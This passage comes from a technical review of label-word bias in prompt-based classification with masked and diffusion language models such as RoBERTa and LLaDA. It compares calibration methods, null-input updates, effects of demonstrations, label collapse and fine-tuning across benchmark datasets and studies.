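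Zhao, Yang and Chen (2025), in *Debiasing the Fine-Grained Classification Task in LLMs with Bias-Aware PEFT*, used the same technique on Gemma 2 9B and a set of tweets labelled with emotions. Common labels such as "anger" scored higher than rare ones such as "anticipation" from the middle layers onwards, and the gap widened with depth. They conclude that errors accumulate through the layers. Scores may also grow towards the output, which would widen every gap, including the useful ones between texts that express an emotion and texts that don't.

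### Does the update separate the classes better?

A fixed offset can't change the order of the texts, but an update to the parameters could in principle. Let $\delta$ be the change in the bias parameters, $g(x)$ the gradient of the log-odds for text $x$ with respect to them, and $\bar g$ the average of $g(x)$ over all texts. For a small update, the log-odds change by approximately

$$g(x)\cdot\delta = \underbrace{\bar g\cdot\delta}_{\text{the same for every text}} + \underbrace{(g(x)-\bar g)\cdot\delta}_{\text{depends on the text}}$$

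The per-word constants in the output layer add the same amount for every text, so they affect only the fixed part. Constants in earlier layers affect both parts, because later layers combine them with values that depend on the text. The text-dependent part can improve or worsen the order of the texts, and the training does not favor improvement, because null inputs carry no information about which texts belong to which class.

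He and colleagues believe that the update improves separation. As evidence, they plot RoBERTa's states at the blank for texts from Subj, with objective and subjective sentences in different colours. The colours are mixed in the original model and more clearly apart after one batch, which they say explains the gain in accuracy.

The plots come from t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional points on a page so that near neighbours stay close together. It is useful for exploring data but a poor measure of separation. The layout depends on the settings and a random starting point, so two plots of the same states can look different, and the distances between clusters have no reliable meaning. One pair of plots for one dataset is therefore weak evidence.

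He and colleagues also read the mixed colours in the first plot as a sign that the model leans towards one class, but mixed colours suggest weak evidence about the class instead. A skewed prior would not mix the colours, because t-SNE works from the distances between points, and adding the same vector to every state leaves those distances unchanged. Any real change between the plots must come from the text-dependent part of the update.

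The accuracy gain on Subj, the dataset in the plots, doesn't require any such change, because a better threshold is enough to explain all of it. The output correction can only shift the threshold between two classes, yet it reached 64.0%, compared with 62.7% for the update. The area under the ROC curve, before and after the update, would show directly whether the update does more than shift the threshold, but He and colleagues did not report it.

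### Methods that use labels to separate the classes

Later work that aims to improve separation relies on labelled examples. Gundem and colleagues, who fit a slope as well as an offset, take these examples from the prompt. They hold out some of the demonstrations, classify them with the rest as context, and repeat this with different subsets and orders.

*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) drops label words altogether. Its method, hidden calibration, compares a text's hidden state with the average hidden state of each class. The researchers argue that most corrections of label probabilities only shift or only rescale them, and that doing both could bring the decision boundary close to the one they find from hidden states. Computing the class averages takes more labelled texts than a prompt usually contains.

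The method most similar to the null-input update is that of Zhao, Yang and Chen, which also changes a small part of the model, under 1% of its parameters. They distinguish a preference for certain labels from a weak ability to recognise when a label applies, and use a separate loss for each. For each label, they compute its average score over the texts it applies to and its average score over all other texts. One loss pulls these averages towards common values across labels, so that "anger" no longer scores higher than "anticipation" by default. The other pushes the two averages for each label further apart. The first loss has much the same aim as He and colleagues' loss. The second requires texts with known labels, so it can't be computed from null inputs.

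Zhao, Yang and Chen train on labelled data and change two matrices in one middle layer. They choose the layer by testing where a wrong label disturbs the output most. Across five models and five tasks with fine-grained labels, their method had the highest score in 21 of 25 cases. Contextual calibration, which uses no labels, lowered the original model's score in 17 of the 25.

Much of that advantage comes from labelled training itself. On five-level film reviews, Zhao, Yang and Chen's method raised Gemma 2 2B's score from 38.4 to 55.7. LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices without any loss aimed at bias, raised it to 54.8. The two extra losses made more difference on GoEmotions, which has many closely related emotion labels. The score there rose from 28.0 to 50.1 with LoRA and to 56.2 with Zhao, Yang and Chen's method.

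## What a few labelled examples change

Output corrections and the null-input update need no labelled examples. When a few are available, they can change the label prior either as demonstrations in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Demonstrations leave the model's parameters unchanged but add their own bias toward some labels. Fine-tuning changes the scores of the label words directly, so there is less bias left to correct.

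### Majority label bias and recency bias

Let $D$ be the demonstrations in the prompt. The log-odds between two label words then have three parts:

$$\log \frac{P(v_1 \mid x, D, T)}{P(v_2 \mid x, D, T)} = a + d(D) + e(x, D)$$

The offset $a$ is present without demonstrations, $d(D)$ is the shift the demonstrations add for every text, and $e(x, D)$ is the evidence from the text, which good demonstrations should strengthen. A null input measures $a + d(D)$ in the full prompt and $a$ alone in the bare template. In the prompt where GPT-3 assigned "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A", $a + d(D)$ is 0.48.

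Zhao and colleagues found that demonstrations add two biases. Majority label bias favours the label that most of the demonstrations carry, and recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. With three positive film reviews followed by one negative review, the smallest GPT-3 they tested (2.7 billion parameters) classified nearly 90% of a balanced test set as negative, so position outweighed the majority. With only two demonstrations, one positive and one negative, accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

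The added offset can hide what the model has learned from a demonstration. On DBPedia, a single demonstration lowered the same model's accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model mostly predicted the demonstration's class. After contextual calibration, the demonstration instead raised accuracy from 38.7% to 61.6%.

In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) offer an explanation based on attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information from one position in the input to another. They replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar" and found 12 heads, about 1% of the total, on which the task depended. Disabling them cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. In their account, each of these heads compares the text to be classified with every demonstration and copies the labels of those that match, weighted by the strength of the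 match.

Majority label bias follows from adding up the weights. If four demonstrations match equally well and three are positive, "positive" gets three quarters of the total. Recency bias follows if later positions get more weight. With hypothetical weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, a final negative example outweighs three positive ones by 0.6 to 0.4. Yu and Ananiadou tested this by adjusting the weights in these heads, which reduced majority label bias by 22% and recency bias by 17%. Most of both biases remained, so either the explanation is incomplete or the adjustment was too crude.

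### Label collapse with balanced demonstrations

Majority label bias should vanish if every class has the same number of demonstrations. Guo and Yuan tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters under this condition and found that they often still didn't label texts sensibly. LLaDA, its chat-tuned version LLaDA-Instruct, and iLLaDA are masked diffusion models, while Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 process text from left to right. The tasks were classifying film reviews by sentiment and short texts as safe or unsafe.

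The experiments used 20 pairs of label words and up to 30 demonstrations, in four arrangements: alternating labels, all of one class and then all of the other, blocks of three, and random order. For ten pairs of opposites, such as "wet" and "dry", the same film reviews served as demonstrations and only the label words changed.

In label collapse, a model gives nearly every text the same label, so its accuracy on a balanced test is about 50%, which looks like guessing. Guo and Yuan detect collapse from the log-odds of the two label words at the answer slot, read from a single pass through the model. If the log-odds are large and have the same sign for every text, the label doesn't depend on the text. When they flagged conditions with log-odds above 3 or below −3, 92.5% of the flagged conditions had collapsed when the model generated its answers, and these included 84.7% of all collapses.

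The table gives the share of 200 texts that received the first word of the pair, with eight demonstrations in alternating order.

| Label words | LLaDA | iLLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama 3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle / square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| positive / negative | 89% | 50% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| safe / unsafe | 35% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| yes / no | 46% | 48% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
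| strong / weak | 49% | 48% | 47% | 59% | 48% |

Every model collapsed on some pairs. "Circle" and "square" failed in all five models, and "strong" and "weak" was the only pair that worked in all five. Even the natural words for sentiment failed in four. Collapse also occurred with three additional pairs whose two words had the same number of tokens in every model, so length was not the cause.

### Where the preference sits

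If the collapse came from pre-training, it should go toward the label favoured by the model's prior without demonstrations. It did in 33 of 45 collapsed combinations of model and word pair, where chance would give about 22. When the prior was stronger than 1 in log-odds, it did in 24 of 29. Guo and Yuan also measured a cruder prior by removing the text and leaving only the answer slot, and the collapse went toward the label this prior favoured in 28 of 37 cases. Corpus word frequency matched the direction in only 7 of 14, so the model's own scores predict it better than word frequency does.

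In the earlier logit-lens results, which come from prompts with eight demonstrations, most of this preference appears late in the network. The exceptions are some word pairs in LLaDA. The gap is already large at the embeddings for "safe"/"unsafe" and "circle"/"square", but it appears near the end for "positive"/"negative" and "hot"/"cold". Reading early layers through the final output layer is a rough method, because training doesn't require those layers to be readable that way.

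At eight demonstrations, 45 of 86 cases had collapsed (a separate count from the 45 above, which covers all prompts with at least four demonstrations). The table compares the null-input correction and batch calibration with a third reference, the same text's log-odds without demonstrations.

| Reference subtracted from the log-odds | Cases brought back to balance |
|---|---|
| The same text's log-odds without demonstrations | 4 of 45 |
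| Null inputs placed after the demonstrations | 16 of 45 |
| Average over the test texts (batch calibration) | 45 of 45, with accuracy restored in 36 |

One number per case was enough to restore balance everywhere, so the preference is nearly the same for every real text.

The poor result in the first row suggests that the zero-shot prior is only part of that offset. If the prior alone caused the collapse, subtracting the zero-shot log-odds should have removed much of it, although the subtraction also removes whatever the text contributed without demonstrations. The second row is consistent with this. The null inputs followed the same demonstrations as the real texts and usually gave too small an offset, so something about a real text, or about a real text after real demonstrations, strengthens the preference further. In LLaDA, the null-input correction kept "positive" and "negative" balanced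 with up to 16 demonstrations, but with 24 the model again answered "positive" every time.

The second row covers several kinds of null input, including the null prompts of He and colleagues, but does not test their parameter update.

### When demonstrations override the prior

In 12 of the 45 collapsed combinations, the model collapsed to a label that its prior did not favour. Without demonstrations, Llama 3 favoured "wet" by 2.07 in log-odds, but with them it collapsed to "dry". iLLaDA gave "safe" a probability of 61% without demonstrations, but it labelled every text unsafe in all 51 conditions with at least four demonstrations.

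Demonstrations can also usefully override a prior. On film reviews without demonstrations, LLaDA gave "positive" an average of 77% and iLLaDA gave it 70%. With demonstrations, iLLaDA's predictions were balanced and 87% to 96% accurate, while LLaDA's accuracy stayed near 51%. The size of the prior therefore doesn't predict whether demonstrations will overcome it. Guo and Yuan attribute the difference to pre-training, but iLLaDA was trained on about five times as many tokens, with different data and a different procedure, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

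For some label pairs, the order of the demonstrations decides which label the models collapse to. With "ancient" for positive and "modern" for negative, LLaDA, LLaDA-Instruct and Llama 3 answered "ancient" for at least 93% of texts when the labels alternated. When all the negative examples came last, just before the text to be classified, all five models answered "modern" for 83% to 93% of texts, as recency bias predicts.

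A single final example often did not pull predictions towards its own label. An alternating prompt with an odd number of demonstrations ends on a positive example and contains one more positive than negative, so the biases found in GPT-3, towards the last label and the most frequent one, should both favour the positive word. But with "clean" as the positive word and "toxic" as the negative, iLLaDA answered "clean" for at most 5% of texts at odd counts and for 18% to 99% at even counts. Guo and Yuan have no explanation for this. No arrangement of demonstrations corrected the strongest collapses, such as "circle" over "square".

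With four label words, the prior matters less. In tests of seven models on AG News, the label a model collapsed to was its zero-shot favourite in 144 of 435 collapsed conditions (33%, against 25% by chance). Collapse depended heavily on the choice of label words. With at least 12 demonstrations, LLaDA collapsed in none of 15 conditions with "world", "sports", "business" and "technology", but in all 15 with "north", "south", "east" and "west", always to "west". The chat-tuned LLaDA-Instruct collapsed in 8 of 15 conditions even with the topic words, so sensible label words reduce the risk of collapse but don't eliminate it.

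### Demonstrations in smaller masked models

These models are much larger than RoBERTa-large, and they learn from demonstrations far better. Some of Guo and Yuan's findings depend on how diffusion models generate text. LLaDA-Instruct often answered "true" for nearly every text, although the log-odds from a single pass still separated the classes, so the repeated rounds of filling in added a bias. RoBERTa fills its blank in one pass, so it can't acquire that bias. The zero-shot prior, the log-odds diagnostic and the sensitivity to label words should carry over to RoBERTa more easily, since they need only a blank and scores for the words.

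Gao and colleagues were among the first to try demonstrations in RoBERTa-large without any training. Following GPT-3's approach, they added 32 random examples to the prompt. Eight of the 16 scores they report were higher than with no examples, and eight were lower. Customer-review accuracy rose from 79.5% to 87.4%, while question classification fell from 32.0% to 26.2%. They suspected that the model was too small to use examples this way. The format may also have contributed, because RoBERTa's 512-token limit allows only 16 tokens for each of 32 examples, and many of them probably didn't fit.

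Demonstrations worked better when each prompt had one example per class and predictions were averaged over several prompts. When He and colleagues used this set-up, RoBERTa-large's average score over eight datasets rose by about 11 points. The whole gain came from the three topic datasets, AG News, DBPedia (they used four of its 14 classes) and the question set TREC, where scores rose by 24 to 34 points. Scores on the other five changed by less than four points in either direction.

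Two of those five look like label collapse, although He and colleagues report scores, not label counts. On Subj, accuracy with demonstrations was 47.2%, near chance for two classes, and it varied by only 0.2 points between samples of examples. If the model were using the examples, its accuracy should vary more. On the tweets, the score rose only from 19.7 to 21.0, but subtracting the prior from the model's scores raised it to 40.7.

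RoBERTa-base behaved like GPT-3 on DBPedia. Demonstrations alone changed its accuracy from 57.2% to 56.5%, but with an output correction they raised it from 50.5% to 78.7%. This suggests the model learned from the demonstrations, and that an offset in its outputs hid the gain. The prompts were balanced, so majority label bias cannot explain the offset. It may come from the position of the examples or from the prior the model had before seeing them.

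The position of the demonstrations could matter a good deal. RoBERTa's demonstrations follow the text and its blank, so the first one is nearest the blank. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) placed a block of ten useful examples among 40 irrelevant ones and moved the block through the prompts of two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Accuracy was highest when the useful examples were next to the question. When the researchers moved the question, the best place for the examples moved with it, so the advantage comes from being near the blank rather than from coming last. Accuracy was lowest when the question came at the beginning, where Gao and colleagues put it for RoBERTa.

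Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this locality bias comes from a training loss that gives extra weight to texts with few hidden words, where the neighbouring words are usually enough to predict the hidden ones. BERT and RoBERTa were trained with about 15% of tokens masked, so by the same reasoning they would have a locality bias too. The experiments measured which examples the models use. A preference for the nearest example's label is a likely consequence, but it was not measured directly.

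If RoBERTa has that preference, averaging predictions over several sets of examples, as in the usual set-up, would not remove it. Gao and colleagues' formula lists the classes in a fixed order after the text, so the same class would always be nearest to the blank. Reversing the class order in half of the prompts would cancel most of the effect, and comparing the two halves would measure it. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) found that, among newer left-to-right models, moving the demonstrations changed the predictions of small models most, which is a reason to run the check on a model as small as RoBERTa.

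A masked model much smaller than GPT-3 can still learn from demonstrations. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, tested DeBERTa, an improved BERT that Microsoft released in 2020, in versions from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. With one demonstration, the largest averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 68.9 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Performance rose steadily with size, and more examples helped DeBERTa about as much as they helped a GPT-3 of similar size. DeBERTa encodes relative positions, which lets it read prompts much longer than the 512-token sequences it trained on. Fine-tuning still beat demonstrations by more than 20 points.

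Samuel also found a preference caused by the position of the blank. When the blank came right before the end-of-text marker, DeBERTa tended to fill it with a full stop. Adding two more blanks after it fixed the problem. Extra blanks can hurt larger models, however. Piskorz and colleagues found that LLaDA's accuracy fell steadily as they appended more. Neither effect matters directly when the classifier compares only label words, but both show that a seemingly neutral part of the prompt can shift the scores.

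### Fine-tuning moves the offset first

Fine-tuning on balanced examples pushes the model's average prediction towards an even split. Because that average is over real texts, fine-tuning corrects the offset that matters for classification, without needing a null input.

An offset is a single number per pair of label words, and a few examples can estimate it. In the earlier worked example, the evidence averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other with a standard deviation of 1, and an offset of 2 cuts accuracy from 84.1% to 57.9%. Suppose training only placed the threshold halfway between the two class averages. With $n$ examples per class, the error in the threshold would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2n}$. Expected accuracy would be 81.4% with two examples per class, which recovers most of the loss, and 83.8% with 16.

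The RoBERTa-large results from He and colleagues follow this pattern. The table gives the average accuracy across AG News, DBPedia, TREC and Subj, with and without the null-input update. In the demonstration columns, more labelled examples give a larger pool to draw demonstrations from, but each prompt still contains one per class.

| Labelled examples per class | Demonstrations, original model | Demonstrations, updated model | Fine-tuning, original model | Fine-tuning, updated model |
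|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65.6 | 69.3 | 72.2 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 67.4 | 71.7 | 82.1 | 85.3 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 71.5 | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| 16 | 67.0 | 72.3 | 90.9 | 92.6 |

Applying the update before fine-tuning adds about eight points with two examples per class, three with four, and one to two with eight or more. With demonstrations alone, it adds four to five points however large the pool of examples, because demonstrations don't change the model. Averaged over all eight datasets, the update added about nine points without fine-tuning and two with it.

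The two-example scores are noisy. On TREC, the standard deviation between training samples was 22.6 points for the original model. Most of the eight-point gain comes from TREC and Subj. Hu and colleagues saw no benefit from an output correction even with one example per class, but they averaged over large sets of label words and applied the correction after training. Balancing a model's predictions before it trains on four sentences may help in a way that adjusting its final scores does not.

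Fine-tuning is much slower to change which texts make which word more likely. These associations depend on many parameters, and training on 16 examples per class leaves most of the associations in place. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task, Gao and colleagues reached 77.2% accuracy using "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction. Accuracy after fine-tuning fell to 60.6% when they rotated the same three words among the classes, and to 65.8% when they kept the original words but moved the blank from between the two sentences to the end.

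## How tasks compare

The null-input update raised RoBERTa-large's zero-shot score on all eight of He and colleagues' datasets, with gains ranging from 3.6 points on DBPedia to 32.0 on the tweets. Among the five datasets for which He and colleagues give enough figures to check, those with the most uneven label priors did not gain the most.

### The size of the prior and the size of the gain

For these five datasets, He and colleagues report the variance of the average label probabilities over the null inputs, before and after one batch of the update. The normalised columns below show the variance before the update divided by its maximum for that number of labels.

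| Task | Labels | Variance, before → after | Normalised, if population variance | Normalised, if sample variance | Accuracy, before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 0.033 → 0.022 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 47.0 → 54.5 | 7.5 |
| DBPedia | 4 | 0.130 → 0.025 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 3.6 |
| TREC | 6 | 0.025 → 0.011 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 24.0 → 31.1 | 7.1 |
| Subj | 2 | 0.195 → 0.112 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 50.8 → 62.7 | 11.9 |
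| SST-5 | 5 | 0.011 → 0.011 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 31.5 → 37.5 | 6.0 |

He and colleagues don't say whether they used the population variance or the sample variance. They ran their experiments in PyTorch, which uses the sample variance by default, but that is only a weak reason to prefer the second normalised column. The formula determines whether Subj or DBPedia has the more uneven prior, because the sample variance is double the population variance for two labels but only a third larger for four. Subj's variance of 0.195 means a prior of about 94% against 6% under the population formula and 81% against 19% under the sample formula.

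Neither the population formula nor the sample formula puts the tasks in the order of their gains. The rank correlation between prior and gain is 0.30 with the population formula and −0.10 with the sample formula. With only five tasks, the correlation would be significant at the 5% level only if the two orders matched perfectly, so a moderate relationship could still exist. AG News and DBPedia can be compared most directly because both have four labels and so need no normalising. DBPedia has four times the variance of AG News but half the gain.

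The share of the prior's variance that the update removed doesn't predict the gain either. The variance fell by 81% on DBPedia, which gained least, and by 43% on Subj, which gained most. On Subj, well over half of the offset in log-odds remained after the update. On SST-5, the variance was the same to three decimal places before and after the update, yet accuracy rose by six points. This may be because variance doesn't depend on which word the model favours. A prior that gives one word about 40% and the other four about 15% each has the same variance whichever word gets the 40%, so the update could have moved the preference from one word to another.

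### Why the measured prior is a poor guide

A null input may not measure the offset that real texts have. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2023), in *Unleashing the Multilingual Encoder Potential*, give an example with BERT-base and product reviews, using the template "All in all, it was [MASK]." and the label words "good" and "bad". With only a mask token in place of the review, "good" gets 92%. On real reviews, the best rule is to answer "positive" only when "good" exceeds about 96%. The two thresholds look close, but in log-odds they are 2.4 and 3.2, and many reviews lie between them:

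| Threshold for "positive" | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% (no correction) | 54.6% |
| Prior from the mask token | 61.7% |
| Average over the test reviews | 71.3% |
| Learned from 16 labelled reviews per class | 76.0% |

The null input found the right direction and about three quarters of the offset, but this recovered only a third of the available accuracy.

The gain also depends on how strong the evidence is. In the earlier worked example, the evidence averaged +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and removing an offset of 2 added 26 points. The same correction would add only about 8 points if the averages were ±0.25, because the model could barely tell the classes apart. It would also add about 8 if they were ±3, because most texts would already have enough evidence to overcome the offset. Correction can therefore add little on a task with a large prior if the evidence is either very weak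 or very strong.

DBPedia's small gain may come from its prompt, since evening out the prior won't fix answers to the wrong question. He and colleagues end each encyclopedia entry with "It is about [MASK].", which prompts for a topic, but the classes are types of thing, such as companies and artists. Hu and colleagues point out that an entry on an audio company may mostly discuss music and albums, although the correct label is "company". Their templates therefore name the entry's subject and prompt for what it is. Hu and colleagues scored 66.6% without correction on all 14 classes, whereas He and colleagues scored 58.2% on four.

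### All eight datasets

The table shows RoBERTa-large's scores on every dataset. The first five rows report accuracy, and the last three, which are aspect-level sentiment tasks, report weighted F1. The fine-tuned models were trained on 16 labelled examples per class, without demonstrations.

| Task | Zero-shot, original | Zero-shot, output correction | Zero-shot, null-input update | Fine-tuned, original | Fine-tuned after the update |
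|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 47.0 | 54.3 | 54.5 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| DBPedia | 58.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| TREC | 24.0 | 29.4 | 31.1 | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| Subj | 50.8 | 64.0 | 62.7 | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| SST-5 | 31.5 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| Laptop reviews | 54.6 | 58.3 | 59.6 | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Restaurant reviews | 68.6 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 82.0 |
| Twitter | 19.7 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 57.0 |

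After the update to remove its prior, the zero-shot model scored 51.7 on the tweets, the same as the original model after fine-tuning on 48 labelled tweets. On the three topic datasets, it was still 34 to 58 points below the fine-tuned model, so most of its errors there had causes other than the prior.

The mix of classes helps to explain the low starting score on Twitter. In the dataset's standard test set, half of the tweets are neutral and a quarter each are positive and negative. Always answering "okay" would score 33.3, well above the original model's 19.7. To score that low, the model must have mislabelled at least half of the neutral tweets, so it probably favoured "great" or "terrible" over "okay". About two thirds of the opinions in the restaurant test set are positive, so favouring "great" would do much less harm there. This may be why the model started at 68.6 on restaurant reviews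 and gained only 4.2 points.

### Pairs of sentences

He and colleagues also tested four tasks that compare two texts. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. In MRPC and QQP, it decides whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing.

| Task | Zero-shot, original | Zero-shot, updated | Fine-tuned, original | Fine-tuned after the update |
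|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 32.7 | 37.7 | 67.9 | 68.6 |
| SNLI | 33.6 | 36.7 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| MRPC | 51.1 | 53.6 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| QQP | 50.8 | 54.6 | 65.2 | 66.2 |

The zero-shot scores are at about the level of guessing before the update and stay near it afterward. He and colleagues suggest that the model is too weak for these tasks without training, and that their null inputs, which are single sentences, don't match a prompt with two. The mismatch could limit the gain from the update but can't explain why the scores were low before it. The prompt may also contribute. Using the same model with no correction, Schick and Schütze got an average of 39.1% on MNLI, and 43.8% with their best combination of template and label words, which is six points more than He and colleagues' updated model.

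Nie and colleagues' results suggest complete label collapse on two paraphrase tasks, PAWS-X and QQP. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base both scored 31.2 on PAWS-X and 26.9 on QQP. Two models would be unlikely to match to one decimal place unless both gave every pair the same label. The PAWS-X figure is listed as an accuracy, but it fits macro-F1 better. Nie and colleagues report an accuracy of 45.4% elsewhere on this task, and a constant answer with that accuracy has a macro-F1 of 0.454/1.454 = 31.2%. Dividing each label's probability by its average over the test pairs raised RoBERTa-base to 44.4 on PAWS-X and 50.1 on QQP. Balanced guessing would score about 50, so the correction probably removed the collapse but revealed little information about the correct labels.

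### Which task gains most depends on the yardstick

Hu and colleagues' correction, which divides the model's predictions by their average on 200 unlabelled texts, also helped some tasks more than others. The table gives RoBERTa-large's zero-shot scores with one label word per class.

| Task | Classes | Average over four templates | Gain | Best template | Gain | Share of errors removed, on average |
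|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75.1 → 79.9 | 4.8 | 79.0 → 81.0 | 2.0 | 19% |
| DBPedia | 14 | 66.6 → 73.9 | 7.3 | 68.4 → 82.6 | 14.2 | 22% |
| Yahoo questions | 10 | 45.4 → 58.0 | 12.6 | 52.0 → 58.8 | 6.8 | 23% |
| Amazon reviews | 2 | 80.2 → 91.4 | 11.2 | 87.8 → 93.5 | 5.7 | 57% |
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 86.4 → 91.6 | 5.2 | 92.0 → 93.7 | 1.7 | 38% |

Yahoo gains the most points from the correction, Amazon loses the largest share of its errors, and DBPedia gains the most with the best template. The two-class tasks lose the largest share of their errors, perhaps because they need only one offset, while DBPedia needs 13. The correction makes results vary more across templates only on DBPedia, where the standard error rises from 2.3 to 4.9 points. It falls on the other four tasks.

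### Why AG News scores 47% in one paper and 75% in another

RoBERTa-large's uncorrected accuracy on AG News was 47.0% for He and colleagues and 75.1% for Hu and colleagues, although both asked the same model to choose among the same four classes. Other results show the same spread:

| Study | Model | Template | Word for the class World | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | "It is about [MASK]." after the story | World | 47.0 | 54.5 |
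| Schick and Schütze | RoBERTa-large | Average of six | World | 69.5 | – |
| Hu and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Average of four | politics | 75.1 | 79.9 |
| He and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | "It is about [MASK]." after the story | World | 37.8 | 49.0 |
| Nie and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | "[MASK] News:" before the story | World | 76.2 | 78.4 |

With a good prompt, the smaller model beat the larger one by 29 points. Differences between test samples can't explain this gap. Hu and colleagues used all 7,600 test items and He and colleagues used a random sample, but even a sample of 800 has a standard error of only 1.8 points.

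The word "politics" isn't essential either, since Schick and Schütze and Nie and colleagues did well with "World". That leaves the template and how the label words fit into it. One of Hu and colleagues' four templates, "This topic is about [MASK].", is almost the same as He and colleagues'. The four averaged 75.1% and the best scored 79.0%, so each scored at least 63.4%. Replacing "It is" with "This topic is" and changing the label words therefore raised the score by at least 16 points.

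Capital letters may be part of the reason. "World" and "Sports" look natural in "World News:" or in brackets after a headline, as in Schick and Schütze's templates. "It is about World." is odd English, and RoBERTa has separate tokens for "World" and "world". When Hu and colleagues adapted Schick and Schütze's best template, "[MASK] News:", they changed it to "A [MASK] news:" because the original needs a capitalised word and their label words were lowercase. None of these studies tested capitals on their own, so the explanation remains a guess.

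The choice of prompt affects more than the prior. After correction, the two papers' scores were still 25 points apart, compared with 28 before. He and colleagues' prompt therefore seems to extract less evidence from the story, or their correction missed most of the offset. In their tests with five templates, such as "It pertains to [MASK]." and "In relation to [MASK].", the update raised average accuracy and reduced the variation between templates. But all five put the blank after the story and a phrase like "about" or "on", so they cover a narrow range of prompts.

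Labelled examples close the gap. He and colleagues' fine-tuned model reached 89.1% with 16 examples per class, and Hu and colleagues' reached 86.5% with 20. A prompt that does badly zero-shot can evidently work well once the model has trained on it.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A small experiment could settle the AG News puzzle. It would run He and colleagues' template and one of Hu and colleagues' templates with each set of label words on the same 7,600 stories, which would take four passes through the test set and no training. The results would show how much the template and the label words each contribute, and repeating the runs with and without a correction would show how much of each contribution is an offset.

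Comparing different tasks is harder, because a film review and a news story can't share a template. Testing several templates per task and reporting the spread would at least keep the effect of one unlucky wording from being mistaken for a property of the task. The tasks also need the same number of classes, since a random guess is right 25% of the time on He and colleagues' version of DBPedia and 7% of the time on Hu and colleagues'. The metric and the mix of classes matter too, as the tweets show.

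How researchers choose prompts can affect the size of the gain from bias correction. Nie and colleagues picked their templates in preliminary experiments, and the best correction added only 2.2 points to their AG News prompt. Correction can add much more to a weak prompt, but that larger gain doesn't mean the resulting classifier is better.

Even with the prompts fixed, the ranking of tasks depends on the correction. Nie and colleagues tested several corrections on the same tasks with RoBERTa-base, and the table compares two of them. One divides by the probabilities for a mask token, as in contextual calibration. The other divides by the average probabilities over the test texts, which is Hu and colleagues' method with the test set as the sample. The first five rows are accuracies and the last two are F1.

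| Task | No correction | Mask token as reference | Test texts as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 76.2 | 74.1 | 78.4 |
| Amazon, positive or negative | 66.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |
| Amazon, one to five stars | 24.3 | 20.0 | 34.1 |
| MNLI | 44.0 | 39.8 | 46.4 |
| Yahoo questions | 32.4 | 15.2 | 42.9 |
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 39.6 | 23.6 | 48.2 |
| QQP | 26.9 | 39.8 | 50.1 |

Correcting with a prior estimated from the mask token lowered the score on Yahoo by 17 points, while estimating the prior from the test texts raised it by 10. On the two-class Amazon reviews, the mask token worked better. Across all 11 tasks, the average score was 41.3 without correction, 40.0 with the mask token and 51.0 with the test texts. The gain from removing the prior therefore depends on both the task and how the prior is estimated.

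Nie and colleagues also trained the offsets on a few labelled examples, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Their method, Penalty, starts by subtracting the mask-token prior from each label word's probability. Whenever the model mislabels a training text, training raises the penalty on the predicted word and lowers the one on the correct word. On AG News, training on 16 examples per class raised RoBERTa-base from 75.6% to 78.3%, no better than the 78.4% from unlabelled test texts. Labels helped most on the two-way Amazon reviews, where the unlabelled estimate had missed part of the offset. Training reached 85.1% there, well above both corrections in the table.

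### Other languages

Corrections also help multilingual encoders. Nie and colleagues tested the base sizes of multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. For AG News, they machine-translated the test set into about 25 languages, many of them rare or absent in mBERT's pre-training text. The other three tasks came with test sets in mostly well-resourced languages. The table gives averages over languages, with the test texts as reference.

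| Task | mBERT, before | mBERT, after | XLM-R, before | XLM-R, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 32.8 | 53.8 | 45.4 | 63.3 |
| Amazon, one to five stars | 20.5 | 25.1 | 21.9 | 28.9 |
| XNLI (MNLI in other languages) | 33.6 | 34.9 | 35.0 | 37.8 |
| PAWS-X | 33.9 | 49.2 | 31.7 | 46.3 |
| Average | 30.2 | 40.8 | 33.5 | 44.1 |

AG News gained most, by 21 points for mBERT and 18 for XLM-R. The star ratings and XNLI started near chance and moved little, as the sentence-pair tasks did in English. PAWS-X again rose to just under 50. The test-text average beat the three other corrections on both models, even though two of those had the advantage of labelled examples. For those two, Nie and colleagues report the best scores over several few-shot settings.

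The gain on AG News also varied by language. The table groups mBERT's gains by how much of its pre-training text was in each language, using Nie and colleagues' classification.

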